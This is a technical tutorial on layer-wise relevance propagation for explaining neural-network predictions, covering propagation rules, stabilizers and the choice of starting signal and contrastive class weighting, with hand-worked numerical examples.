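# Choosing the Starting Signal and Reference Point in Backward Relevance Attribution

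## How a prediction is passed back to its inputs

Backward relevance attribution explains a single prediction of a neural network. It takes a value at the network's output, such as the score for "rooster" on one photograph, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer further down, and so on until every input pixel or word has a share, called its *relevance*. The relevances of all inputs form an *attribution map*, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap over the image or text. The best-known family of these methods is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015.

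Two people can apply LRP to the same network and photograph and get different relevance maps, because they must choose which value to send back, what to compare each neuron or input with, and how to treat evidence against the prediction.

### The network and the question

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers in which each neuron takes its input from the layer below. Neuron j multiplies each incoming activation a_i by a weight w_ij, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In most of the networks discussed here that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

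z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j,  a_j = max(0, z_j)

The inputs are the activations of the lowest layer. The top layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its sums z_c are the *logits*, which the softmax function turns into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The *target class* is the class whose score the user wants to explain, normally the one with the highest logit.

An attribution map should show how much of that score came from each input. For a linear model, f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i + b, the obvious share of input i is its own term, w_i x_i. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce the properties that explanations in general should have. The shares should add up, at least roughly, to the output, and they should depend on both the model and the particular input. Their signs should also be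 meaningful. If a classifier separates urban scenes from everything else, for example, buildings and cars should get positive relevance and trees negative. A deep network has no such separate term for each input, so LRP treats each neuron as a small linear model and divides the score one layer at a time.

### The propagation step

Suppose neuron j already holds relevance R_j. Neuron i below it supplied the amount a_i w_ij to its sum, so i receives the corresponding fraction of R_j. Adding up what i receives from all the neurons above gives the generic propagation step:

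R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_i' a_i' w_i'j ) · R_j

Here i' runs over the whole lower layer. For any one neuron j the fractions add up to one, so j hands down exactly what it holds, and the two layers have the same total:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j

This property is called *conservation*. If it holds at every layer, the relevances of the inputs add up to the value the user assigned to the output. A neuron with zero activation receives no relevance, so it passes none on.

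Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in July 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, for neural networks and the older "bag of words" image classifiers. They tested it on classifiers ranging from ones for handwritten digits to a pre-trained network with 1,000 ImageNet categories. They started the backward pass from the classifier's output f(x), taking zero to mean maximal uncertainty and a positive value to mean that the object is present. They defined LRP by a set of constraints and left the exact formula open. Many formulas, called *propagation rules*, have followed, and Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) discuss how to choose one for each layer in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

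Passing relevance back to the inputs takes about as much compute as one backward pass. *DynamicLRP*, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), sends relevance along the graph of operations that libraries such as PyTorch already record to compute gradients.

### A network small enough to do by hand

Take three inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes A and B, and no biases. The input is x = (1, 2, 0). The forward pass runs as follows:

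- h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃) = 3 − 2 + 0 = 1
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 1 + 2 = 3
- z_A = 2h₁ + h₂ = 2 + 3 = 5
- z_B = h₁ + h₂ = 1 + 3 = 4

Softmax gives class A a probability of 73% and class B 27%. The explanation of A starts with its logit, 5, on output A and zero on output B. h₁ contributed 2 of that 5 and h₂ contributed 3, so their relevances are 2 and 3.

One layer down, the contributions to h₁ are 3, −2 and 0, which sum to 1. Since h₁ has relevance 2, the inputs receive 6, −4 and 0 from it. The contributions to h₂ are 1, 2 and 0, which sum to 3. Since h₂ has relevance 3, the inputs receive 1, 2 and 0 from it. Adding the two gives (7, −2, 0). The total is 5, as conservation requires, although x₁ alone receives 7.

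A simple way to avoid such offsetting shares is to leave negative contributions out of the division. With w⁺ = max(0, w), and for layers whose incoming activations are never negative, this is the *z⁺-rule*:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_i' a_i' w_i'j⁺ ) · R_j

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) notes that excitation backprop uses the same formula. This formula is also the special case α = 1, β = 0 of the αβ-rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately. In the example, nothing changes at the top. Only x₁ contributed positively to h₁, so it receives all of h₁'s relevance, while h₂ divides its relevance as before. The map becomes (3, 2, 0), which still sums to 5.

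The relevance of x₂ has changed from −2 to +2, although the network, the input and the starting value are the same. Removing inputs does not settle which map is better. Setting x₂ to zero raises the logit from 5 to 7, which matches the relevance of −2. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it from 5 to 2, because h₁ then shuts off, and this fall of 3 matches the z⁺-rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, rightly distinguish dividing up a prediction from working out what an intervention on an input would do.

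### Why conservation does not settle the map

Bach and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a counterexample in their first paper. It can be restated with the numbers above, where the linear score is 3 − 2 = 1. Dividing that score in proportion to the absolute size of each term gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1, but the second input gets a positive share even though it lowered the score. Assigning each input its own term gives 3 and −2, which also add up to 1.

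*Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the relevance each input receives can depend on how the same function is written. The paper writes one function in two ways, once with a single step that rescales a vector and once with two such steps. It then applies a rule that gives half of the relevance to the vector and half to the scaling factor, whose half is passed back to the inputs in proportion to their squares. One version gives the two inputs 3/4 and 1/4 of the relevance and the other gives them 5/8 and 3/8, although both conserve the total.

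Conservation alone therefore does not determine the rule. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) formulates the choice as an optimization problem, whose solution is the flow of relevance closest to a given reference flow, subject to conservation at every node. Different references yield different rules, including the z⁺-rule and the αβ-rule. This is a tidier foundation than the original heuristics had, but the reference still has to be chosen.

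### What biases and the stabilizer absorb

Practical networks have biases, and a bias is part of the sum that the rule divides. When the denominator includes b_j, the lower layer receives R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j) from neuron j, and the rest is assigned to the bias. If h₁ has a bias of +1, its sum rises to 2. The inputs contribute only 1 of that, so they receive half of h₁'s relevance. With a bias of −0.5, the sum falls to 0.5 and the inputs receive twice h₁'s relevance. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the lower neurons when an exact total matters.

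The second leak is deliberate. When contributions nearly cancel, the denominator comes close to zero and the fractions explode: 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, which makes the fractions 30 and −29. The remedy in the 2015 paper was a small positive constant ε, the *stabilizer*, which pushes the denominator away from zero:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ) · R_j

(For z_j = 0 the sign counts as +1.) Xiong and colleagues show that, without biases, neuron j then loses the fraction ε / (|z_j| + ε) of its relevance. This loss is negligible at the values they used in their experiments, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. It is less negligible at 0.1, the value that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses for a small forecasting network and calls relatively large. In the hand-worked example, ε = 0.1 would absorb about 9% of the relevance of h₁, whose sum is 1, but only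 3% of that of h₂, whose sum is 3. Besides preventing division by zero, a large ε therefore reduces the relevance passed back through neurons with weak or conflicting input, which makes the map sparser. In the extreme, it absorbs all the relevance.

### Sensitivity is a different quantity

Many heatmaps show the plain gradient, ∂z_A/∂x_i, which measures *sensitivity*, or how fast the logit changes when input i changes slightly. In the example the gradient is (7, −1, 8). Its largest entry belongs to x₃, which has value zero and contributed nothing to the prediction. The entry is large because the logit would change a lot if x₃ were present.

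| | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 7 | −1 | 8 | 14 |
| Generic step | 7 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| z⁺-rule | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The gradient's total of 14 does not correspond to anything in the prediction. Bach and colleagues rejected derivatives at x because the slope of a function at a point has no direct relation to its value there. Samek and colleagues (2016) give a visual counterpart to x₃. On a photograph of a scooter, the sensitivity map highlighted the empty street, where motorbike-like shapes would have raised the score, while the LRP map highlighted the scooter.

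The two quantities are close relatives all the same. Multiply each gradient entry by its input and the result is (7, −2, 0), exactly the map from the generic step. To see why, write the relevance of each active neuron as its activation times a factor, R_j = a_j c_j. In a ReLU network without biases the denominator of the generic step equals a_j, so it cancels and leaves

c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j

with the sum running over active neurons. That is the ordinary backpropagation formula for gradients, and starting from the target's logit sets c = 1 at the top. Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence along with its limits: it fails once the network has biases or the user applies different rules in different layers. Where it does hold, LRP inherits the gradient's faults. In deep networks gradients become very noisy, and Samek and colleagues therefore advise keeping the unmodified step for simple functions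 such as the very top layers.

Higgs and colleagues measured how much sensitivity and attribution differ in a network with three hidden ReLU layers, trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection. Across 500 points, the correlation between signed gradients and the signed maps of LRP and gradient × input lay between −0.08 and 0.02. The correlation between absolute values was at most 0.35. Gradient × input correlated at 0.95 with LRP under the ε-stabilized rule, but at only 0.68 with the LRP variant that uses α = 1 and β = 0. The exact figures will not carry over to image classifiers, which are very different from a network with three inputs and continuous outputs, but the ordering of the correlations matches what the algebra predicts.

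### The choices left open

The map worked out by hand depended first on its *starting signal*, the vector of values placed on the output neurons before the backward pass begins. This signal was 5 on class A and 0 on class B. If it were 0 on A and 4 on B instead, the generic step would give (4, 0, 0), where x₂ receives 0 because its effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel. A user could also start from a probability or place values on several classes at once.

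Attribution methods also differ in their point of comparison. The generic step implicitly measures every activation from zero. Other rules compare a neuron with a *root point*, usually a point where its value is zero, and some methods compare the whole input with a *reference input*, such as a black or blurred image. The point of comparison can change the total amount to be distributed as well as how it is divided. For example, the logit of A is 5 for the original input and 7 for the reference input (1, 0, 0), so the amount to distribute is 5 − 7 = −2. All of it goes to x₂ because that is the only input value that differs between the two.

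The two maps for class A differed because the generic step lets positive and negative contributions offset each other, while the z⁺-rule discards the negative ones. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions like these, and that when two maps rest on different assumptions, their disagreement reflects the assumptions and not the model.

Researchers compare the resulting maps mainly with localization and perturbation tests. Localization tests measure how much of the relevance falls on the labelled object. Perturbation tests remove or insert inputs in order of relevance and track the output. In a removal test, a map is rated better if the class score falls steeply early on.

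## Which output value the backward pass starts from

The hand-worked example used the standard start, with the logit of the target class at its own output and zero at every other. *What is relevant in a text document?*, a 2017 study of text classifiers, used this start for each class in turn, and each map summed to the score of its class. If the network ends in a softmax, the softmax is usually removed first, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* did in 2019 for networks that process walking patterns.

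Much of the choice between starting from a logit, a probability or the number 1 has no effect on the resulting picture, as a little linear algebra shows.

### The backward pass as a matrix

The fractions in the generic step depend only on activations and weights. One step is therefore multiplication by a matrix, and so is the whole pass. Write q for the starting signal, with one entry per output neuron:

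R = M q,  M = M₁ M₂ ⋯ M_L

Each column of M_l lists the fractions of one layer-l neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below it. M is determined by the input and the propagation rules and does not depend on q. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write LRP in this form by analogy with the chain rule, which expresses the gradient as a product of Jacobian matrices. The form does not cover methods whose fractions depend on the relevance they divide.

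In the example, output A sends 2/5 of its relevance to h₁ and 3/5 to h₂, while output B sends them 1/4 and 3/4. Under the generic step, h₁ passes on (3, −2, 0) per unit of relevance and h₂ passes on (1/3, 2/3, 0). Multiplying the two matrices gives the relevance that reaches each input for every unit placed on an output:

| | Generic step, from A | Generic step, from B | z⁺-rule, from A | z⁺-rule, from B |
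|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column sums to one, which is conservation in matrix form. Five times the first column is the familiar map (7, −2, 0).

### Scale, sign and sums

Doubling q doubles every relevance value. Software usually divides a map by its total or its largest absolute value before drawing it, which cancels this factor. A start of 5 on A gives (7, −2, 0), and a start of 0.73, the probability of A, gives (1.02, −0.29, 0). Divided by their largest entries, both become (1, −0.29, 0). In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) scale the starting signal to sum to one because this changes only the absolute scale, which doesn't matter for drawing a heatmap or ranking inputs. The scale does matter when someone adds up unscaled maps from many images.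 If the starts are logits, an image with a logit of 20 then counts four times as much as one with a logit of 5.

Reversing the sign of q reverses the sign of every relevance and keeps every magnitude, so starting from −5 on A gives (−7, 2, 0). Nam and Lee (2022) object in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* that this makes the explained value nearly irrelevant. Conservation preserves the output as the evidence for a decision, but raising or lowering that output leaves the direction and relative strength of every attribution unchanged, and making it negative only flips the signs. Their method lets the user vary how much evidence the map has to account for.

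The objection is right about q taken alone, but in a real prediction the logit is also in the denominator of the top layer's fractions. Under the generic step and without biases, neuron j receives (a_j w_jt / z_t) · z_t = a_j w_jt from target output t, which is exactly what it contributed to the logit. Only starting from the logit makes this cancellation work, and the sign matters. Suppose the network had a third output, z_C = h₁ − h₂ = 1 − 3 = −2. Starting from −2, the generic step gives h₁ a relevance of 1 and h₂ a relevance of −3, and the inputs get (2, −4, 0). Starting from the probability of C, which is always positive, reverses these signs, so h₂ appears as evidence for a class whose score it lowered. The logit and the probability therefore give the same picture only when the logit is positive.

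The z⁺-rule needs a starting value with the opposite sign. It sends all of C's relevance to h₁, the only neuron that supported C, and from there to x₁. Starting from −2 therefore gives (−2, 0, 0), which marks x₁, the only input that supports C, as evidence against it. Anyone reading the colours in an explanation of a class with a negative logit has to know which rule the top layer uses.

When the backward pass starts from several outputs at once, the resulting map is the sum of the maps from each output alone. With 5 on A and 4 on B, the generic step gives (7, −2, 0) + (4, 0, 0) = (11, −2, 0). This map explains the sum of the two logits, 9, but does not show how much of x₁'s relevance belongs to each class. After running one pass per class, a user can compute the map for any other start as a weighted sum of the results. Negative weights on rival classes give contrastive starts, which explain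 a difference between scores. If the columns of M are nearly parallel, however, even the choice of class hardly changes the map.

### Why a logit of zero has no fixed meaning

Bach and colleagues took an output of zero to mean maximal uncertainty. That suits a classifier that decides by the sign of a single score, but a softmax classifier decides by differences between scores. Adding the same constant t to every logit changes nothing:

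exp(z_c + t) / Σ_k exp(z_k + t) = exp(t) exp(z_c) / (exp(t) Σ_k exp(z_k)) = p_c

Logits of 5 and 4 and logits of 0 and −1 both give 73% and 27%. In the second case the standard start is zero, and the map for the winning class is blank. (A regression output has no such freedom, though the meaning of its zero depends on the units and on the chosen reference.)

The shift may also vary with the input. The three versions of the example network below differ only in how much of h₂ both logits contain. Since the difference between the logits is always h₁, all three assign the same probabilities to every input.

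| Logit of A | Logit of B | Generic map for A | z⁺ map for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2h₁ + h₂ = 5 | h₁ + h₂ = 4 | (7, −2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |
| 2h₁ = 2 | h₁ = 1 | (6, −4, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2h₁ + 6h₂ = 20 | h₁ + 6h₂ = 19 | (12, 8, 0) | (8, 12, 0) |

x₂ changes from evidence against A to strong evidence for it under the generic step, and from zero relevance to being the most relevant input under the z⁺-rule.

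Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this argument for gradients. Adding the same arbitrary function of the input to all logits does not change the loss or its gradient, but it can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily, so they call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own". *Beyond Softmax* (2025) applies the argument to class activation maps, which are weighted sums of a network's feature maps. It uses the manipulation in the table, adding a constant to all the final weights attached to one feature. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes a practical problem. When developers use such a map during training to discourage reliance on the background, the network can meet that objective by changing the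 map without changing its predictions.

*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), which reconstructs images from logits, notes that training puts no pressure on the shift shared by all logits to follow image features in any systematic way. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss supports this. It equals p_c − t_c on logit c, where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and these values sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the final-layer weights over all classes, which stays at its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. The average logit is thus roughly anchored by the initial weights and any weight decay rather than by the loss.

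Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why the gradients of ordinary networks look sensible if they could be anything. They hypothesized that each logit is also an approximate log-density of the images in its class. In experiments on small-image benchmarks, training that improved this fit made gradient maps more structured and informative, and training that worsened it made them less so. A single-logit map can therefore look convincing because it reflects what images in the class look like, even where those features do not distinguish the class from other classes.

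### Passing the signal through the softmax

"Explaining the probability" can mean two operations. One is to place 0.73 on output A, which only rescales the map. The other is to differentiate the probability itself, so that the signal passes back through the softmax before it reaches the logits. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference d = z₁ − z₂:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),  dp₁/dd = exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d))² = p₁(1 − p₁)

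The chain rule then gives

∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂)

When the backward pass starts from the class 1 probability, the softmax passes back a positive value to the class 1 logit and an equal negative value to the class 2 logit. In the example, the gradients of the two logits are (7, −1, 8) and (4, 0, 4), and their difference is (3, −1, 4). Multiplying this difference by the input and by 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.197 gives relevances of (0.59, −0.39, 0). The relevance of x₂ is now two thirds the size of that of x₁, compared with two sevenths when starting from the class 1 logit, so the inputs' relative relevance changes as well as the scale. The relevances sum to 0.197, so they do not divide the probability of 0.73 among the inputs either.

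The factor p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99. For the same logit gradients, the map is therefore 25 times fainter at 0.99 than at 0.5, and 250 times fainter at 0.999. Because the factor is the same for all inputs of one image, rescaling each map restores its brightness. The factor still causes problems when something depends on the absolute magnitude of the map's values.

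In *Deep Relevance Regularization*, Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell breast from ovarian tumours by the mass spectra of tissue samples, and penalised the size of each relevance map so that the network would rely on few parts of the spectrum. They advise computing the map from logits, because with softmax scores the penalty would fall hardest on training samples near 50% and almost vanish for those the network already classifies well. They wanted the opposite, since a more restricted model can still handle well-classified samples, while difficult ones need flexibility. Softmax scales the map by a factor about 25 times larger at a score of 0.5 than at 0.99, and one part of their penalty squares the map's size, which raises that ratio to about 640. This is a good reason to use logits in a training penalty, but it has little bearing on which score to use for viewing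 a single rescaled map.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities over logits for maps meant to be viewed. An input that raises all logits equally has no effect on the classification, and the gradient of the probability is zero, but the gradient of a single logit can be large. They also show that dividing the gradient of the correct class's probability by that probability gives the input's whole effect on the training loss, apart from its sign. Calculating this from logits would require the gradients of all classes. However, they suggest that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by their average gradient, may do better with logits. They think integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input, should use probabilities.

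*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas recommend, with class-activation methods tending to perform better on probabilities and integration-based methods on logits. For plain gradient methods, the better choice varied. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated and suggests why probabilities might help Grad-CAM. The map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the target's logit map and those of the other classes, so it no longer highlights regions that support another class.

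LRP users mostly start from the logits instead of the softmax output, which saturates when a prediction is confident. But the logits are arbitrary up to a shift, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. For two classes, starting from the log-odds avoids both problems, because the log-odds are z₁ − z₂, which doesn't saturate and cancels any shared constant.

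### Starting at a hidden neuron

The backward pass in R = Mq can also start at a hidden neuron. A user places the neuron's activation on that neuron, sets the rest of its layer to zero, and uses only the matrices below that layer. For h₁ in the example, this gives (3, −2, 0), which shows what made h₁ active but not whether h₁ mattered for any class.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, connect the two. Their method, concept relevance propagation, starts at a class output as usual. At a chosen hidden layer it sets the relevance of all neurons outside a selected set to zero and lets the rest continue downward:

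R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j if neuron j is in the selected set, and 0 otherwise

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to the sum z_j. In the example, the conditional maps for A through h₁ and h₂ are the two shares from the hand calculation, (6, −4, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Each map sums to that hidden neuron's contribution to the logit.

For a single neuron, this conditional map is a rescaled copy of the map that starts at the neuron itself. The conditional map adds information in convolutional networks, where the unit of interest is a channel, the same filter applied at many positions. Different classes can use the same channel at different positions, and the relevance from the layers above weights those positions accordingly. Achtibat and colleagues use conditional maps to split the map for "dog" into parts for channels that they interpret as "fur" or "eye".

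They also choose example images for a channel by its relevance rather than its activation, because a strongly active channel can be useless to the prediction. In the second network in the table of shifted logits, for example, h₂ has an activation of 3 but no relevance for either class. However, relevance can differ between versions of the same classifier. In the same table, h₂'s relevance for A is 3 in the first version and 18 in the third.

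*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies this technique to a network that reads DNA sequences. Relevance starts at the output for one cell type and reaches the sequence only through one chosen filter, so the map shows which bases contribute to that output through that filter.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues extend the idea to neurons in several layers at once and check the result by removing neurons. They measure the joint contribution of two sets of neurons in different layers by taking the original output, subtracting the outputs after removing each set, and adding back the output after removing both. On a small network for handwritten digits, the relevance flowing through both sets correlated at 0.95 with this measure, compared with 0.46 for the sum of their separate relevances. For channels of VGG-16, an image network from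 2014, the correlations were 0.53 and essentially zero. Relevance along a path through the network therefore reflects interactions between neurons, although only roughly in the larger network.

### Averages over many copies of an input

Some users average maps over many altered copies of one image, with added noise or changed colours, to obtain a steadier picture. Binder and colleagues ask how quickly such averages settle. Their bounds hold for any start whose entries are non-negative and sum to one, so a 1 on the target class qualifies and a raw logit does not. Under the z⁺-rule, every fraction in M lies between 0 and 1, and so does every relevance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded quantities, then gives the number of copies m that keeps an input's average relevance within t of its expected value with probability 1 − δ:

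m = (range² / 2) · ln(2/δ) / t²

With a range of 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 185 copies. The number does not depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients contains the product of the weight norms of all layers.

The guarantee is weak in practice. A typical 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so their average relevance is about 0.00002, and an error of 0.1 would be about 5,000 times as large. For the αβ-rule with β above zero and α = 1 + β, the range in a network of n layers becomes 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹. With β = 1 and ten layers, the range is 786,432, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

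Binder and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images on three pretrained networks. For each image, they averaged maps over two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 copies and measured the distance between the two averages. This distance was hundreds to tens of thousands of times larger for squared gradients than for the z⁺-rule, but most of that gap reflects the different numerical scales of the maps. When they scaled each average to the same length, the ratio fell to between 2.1 and 5.1, and at β = 1 it was between 0.9 and 2.2. On Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, the averages converged more slowly for a related rule that favours positive contributions without discarding negative ones than for the gradient.

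The starting value determines how much each copy contributes to these averages, an effect that doesn't arise with a single map. Starting from a 1 on the target class gives every copy the same total relevance, whereas starting from the logit gives copies with higher logits more weight, and any copy with a negative logit contributes a negative total.

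## Starting from the difference between classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that LRP gave almost the same map whichever class they started from. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all pretrained on ImageNet, using the z⁺-rule in every convolutional and fully connected layer above the first. For each image they computed maps for the three most probable classes, plus a fourth map that started from ten classes picked at random from the top 100. All four looked nearly identical. On photographs with both zebras and elephants, the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" each highlighted both animals.

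They blame the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which the forward pass fixes before a class is chosen. A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero receives no relevance. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small region, so it returns all of the region's relevance to the neuron that supplied that activation. Relevance can therefore reach the same neurons, and finally the same pixels, for every class.

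This explains where relevance can be non-zero, but not why the amounts are so similar. In the hand-worked network, A and B have the same masks, yet under the generic step one unit of relevance gives the inputs (1.4, −0.4, 0) from A and (1, 0, 0) from B. The similarity also depends on the z⁺-rule. Its fractions are non-negative, and multiplying them over many layers brings the columns of M closer to parallel. Gu and colleagues rely on the difference in amounts that remains. Pixels specific to a class get somewhat more relevance in that class's map than in others, so subtracting one map from another can reveal them.

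### Contrast with a negated class

Zhang, Lin and colleagues had already encountered the problem with excitation backprop, which uses the z⁺-rule, in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). Their contrastive excitation backprop gives each output neuron an imaginary twin whose incoming weights have the opposite sign. An "elephant" output, for example, gets a "non-elephant" twin. The z⁺-rule sends the elephant signal to the neurons that support that class, and the twin's signal to the neurons that count against it. The method subtracts the second signal from the first just below the output, passes the difference down as usual, and sets negative values in the resulting map to zero.

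Class C from the previous section has z_C = h₁ − h₂. One unit placed on C goes entirely to h₁, and one unit placed on its twin goes entirely to h₂, so subtracting the twin's relevance gives (1, −1) at the hidden layer. Passing this down gives (1, 0, 0) − (1/3, 2/3, 0) = (2/3, −2/3, 0), and setting negative values to zero leaves (2/3, 0, 0). Class A has no negative weights, so its twin passes down no relevance and subtracting it doesn't change the result.

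Zhang and colleagues measured how often the highest point of a map fell on an object of the requested class. On the harder images, those with a small object and at least one other category present, the contrast raised GoogLeNet's accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3% on the VOC 2007 photographs and from 37.1% to 48.3% on COCO. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 42.6% and 19.4%. But when the task was drawing a box around the main object, the contrast raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of an object. The contrast also can't correct what the network has learned. In a picture of a sink, the map highlighted the faucet, which often appears alongside sinks.

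Negating the weights helps only if the rule treats positive and negative weights differently. For class activation maps, the twin's map is the original with its signs reversed, so subtracting it doubles every value, and accuracy stayed at 61.9%. For maps of gradient magnitudes, the two maps are identical, so their difference is zero everywhere.

### How much to subtract for each rival

Gu and colleagues brought the idea to LRP in two forms, both called contrastive LRP. One negates the last layer's weights as above, but starts from the target's logit z_t. The other places z_t on the target and −z_t/(N − 1) on each of the network's other N − 1 classes. In both forms, conservation gives the two maps the same total, so one can be subtracted from the other without rescaling. Both forms then set negative values in the difference to zero.

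When the penalty is spread evenly, it does not depend on how strongly each class competes with the target. With logits of 4, 3 and 0, the starting signal for the first class is (4, −2, −2), so the second class, a close rival, gets the same penalty as the third, which has a very low probability. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each rival gets about a thousandth of the total penalty.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, set the penalties by probability instead. They start from the gradient of the target's probability with respect to each logit:

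- on the target: p_t(1 − p_t)
- on every other class n: −p_t p_n

In the example, the probabilities of the target, the close rival and the distant rival are about 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. The starting signal is 0.721 × 0.279 ≈ 0.201 for the target, −0.191 for the close rival and −0.010 for the distant one.

| Start | Logit 4 (target) | Logit 3 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LRP | 4 | 0 | 0 |
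| Contrastive LRP, even spread | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0.201 | −0.191 | −0.010 |
| Gradient of the log-odds | 1 | −0.953 | −0.047 |

The last two rows differ only in scale. The target's log-odds are

log( p_t / (1 − p_t) ) = z_t − log Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k)

Their derivative is 1 with respect to z_t, and for every other class n it is

−exp(z_n) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k) = −p_n / (1 − p_t)

Multiplying both by p_t(1 − p_t) gives exactly the softmax-gradient start. That factor disappears when software rescales the map.

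In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) derive the same weights differently. Their *weighted contrast* subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps from the target's map. The weights come from a softmax over the other classes, excluding the target. For gradient methods, they prove that this is equivalent to explaining the target's probability, up to scale, so one backward pass can replace N. They compared it with subtracting an even average ("mean contrast") and with subtracting only the map of the strongest other class ("max contrast").

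On Grad-CAM maps of birds from 200 species, mean contrast looked almost the same as no contrast, because the rivals' positive and negative values cancelled in the average. But evenly spread contrastive LRP does have a visible effect. Under the z⁺-rule, every rival's map is non-negative and has the same total per unit of relevance, so nothing cancels when the maps are averaged. The average keeps the part that all classes have in common, and subtracting it changes the map a great deal.

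Max contrast produces exactly opposite maps for the top two classes and gives no information about the third. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. Only the weighted version showed that the head supported the cowbird more than the ani.

Wang and Wang also tested the maps on nine networks by shifting each pixel of 50,000 ImageNet images slightly up or down, according to the sign of its value in the map. Shifts based on the plain gradient of the logit raised the logit but did not reliably raise probability or accuracy. Shifts based on the weighted contrast raised probability and accuracy more than the other methods did. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test and confirmed the pattern. They first had to correct an equation, and they learned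 from Wang and Wang that the original perturbations had been three times as large as published.

### The log-odds as a soft minimum

Instead of changing the start, a user can extend the network until its output is the log-odds, and explain that output. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe this approach and call it *neuralization*. Write a for the activations below the last layer and w_k for the weights leading to class k. Leaving out biases, the target's lead over class k is

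d_k = z_t − z_k = (w_t − w_k)ᵀ a

Substituting this into the formula for the log-odds gives

log( p_t / (1 − p_t) ) = −log Σ_{k≠t} exp(−d_k)

The right-hand side is a *soft minimum*, which is close to the smallest d_k and lies below it if several rivals are nearly as close. The target's log-odds are therefore approximately its lead over its nearest rival. With logits of 4, 3 and 0, the leads are 1 and 4, and the soft minimum is 0.95. The extra layers use the differences between the weights as new weights to compute each lead, then take the soft minimum. About 95% of the soft minimum's sensitivity is to the lead of 1 and 5% to the lead of 4, which matches the penalties in the table.

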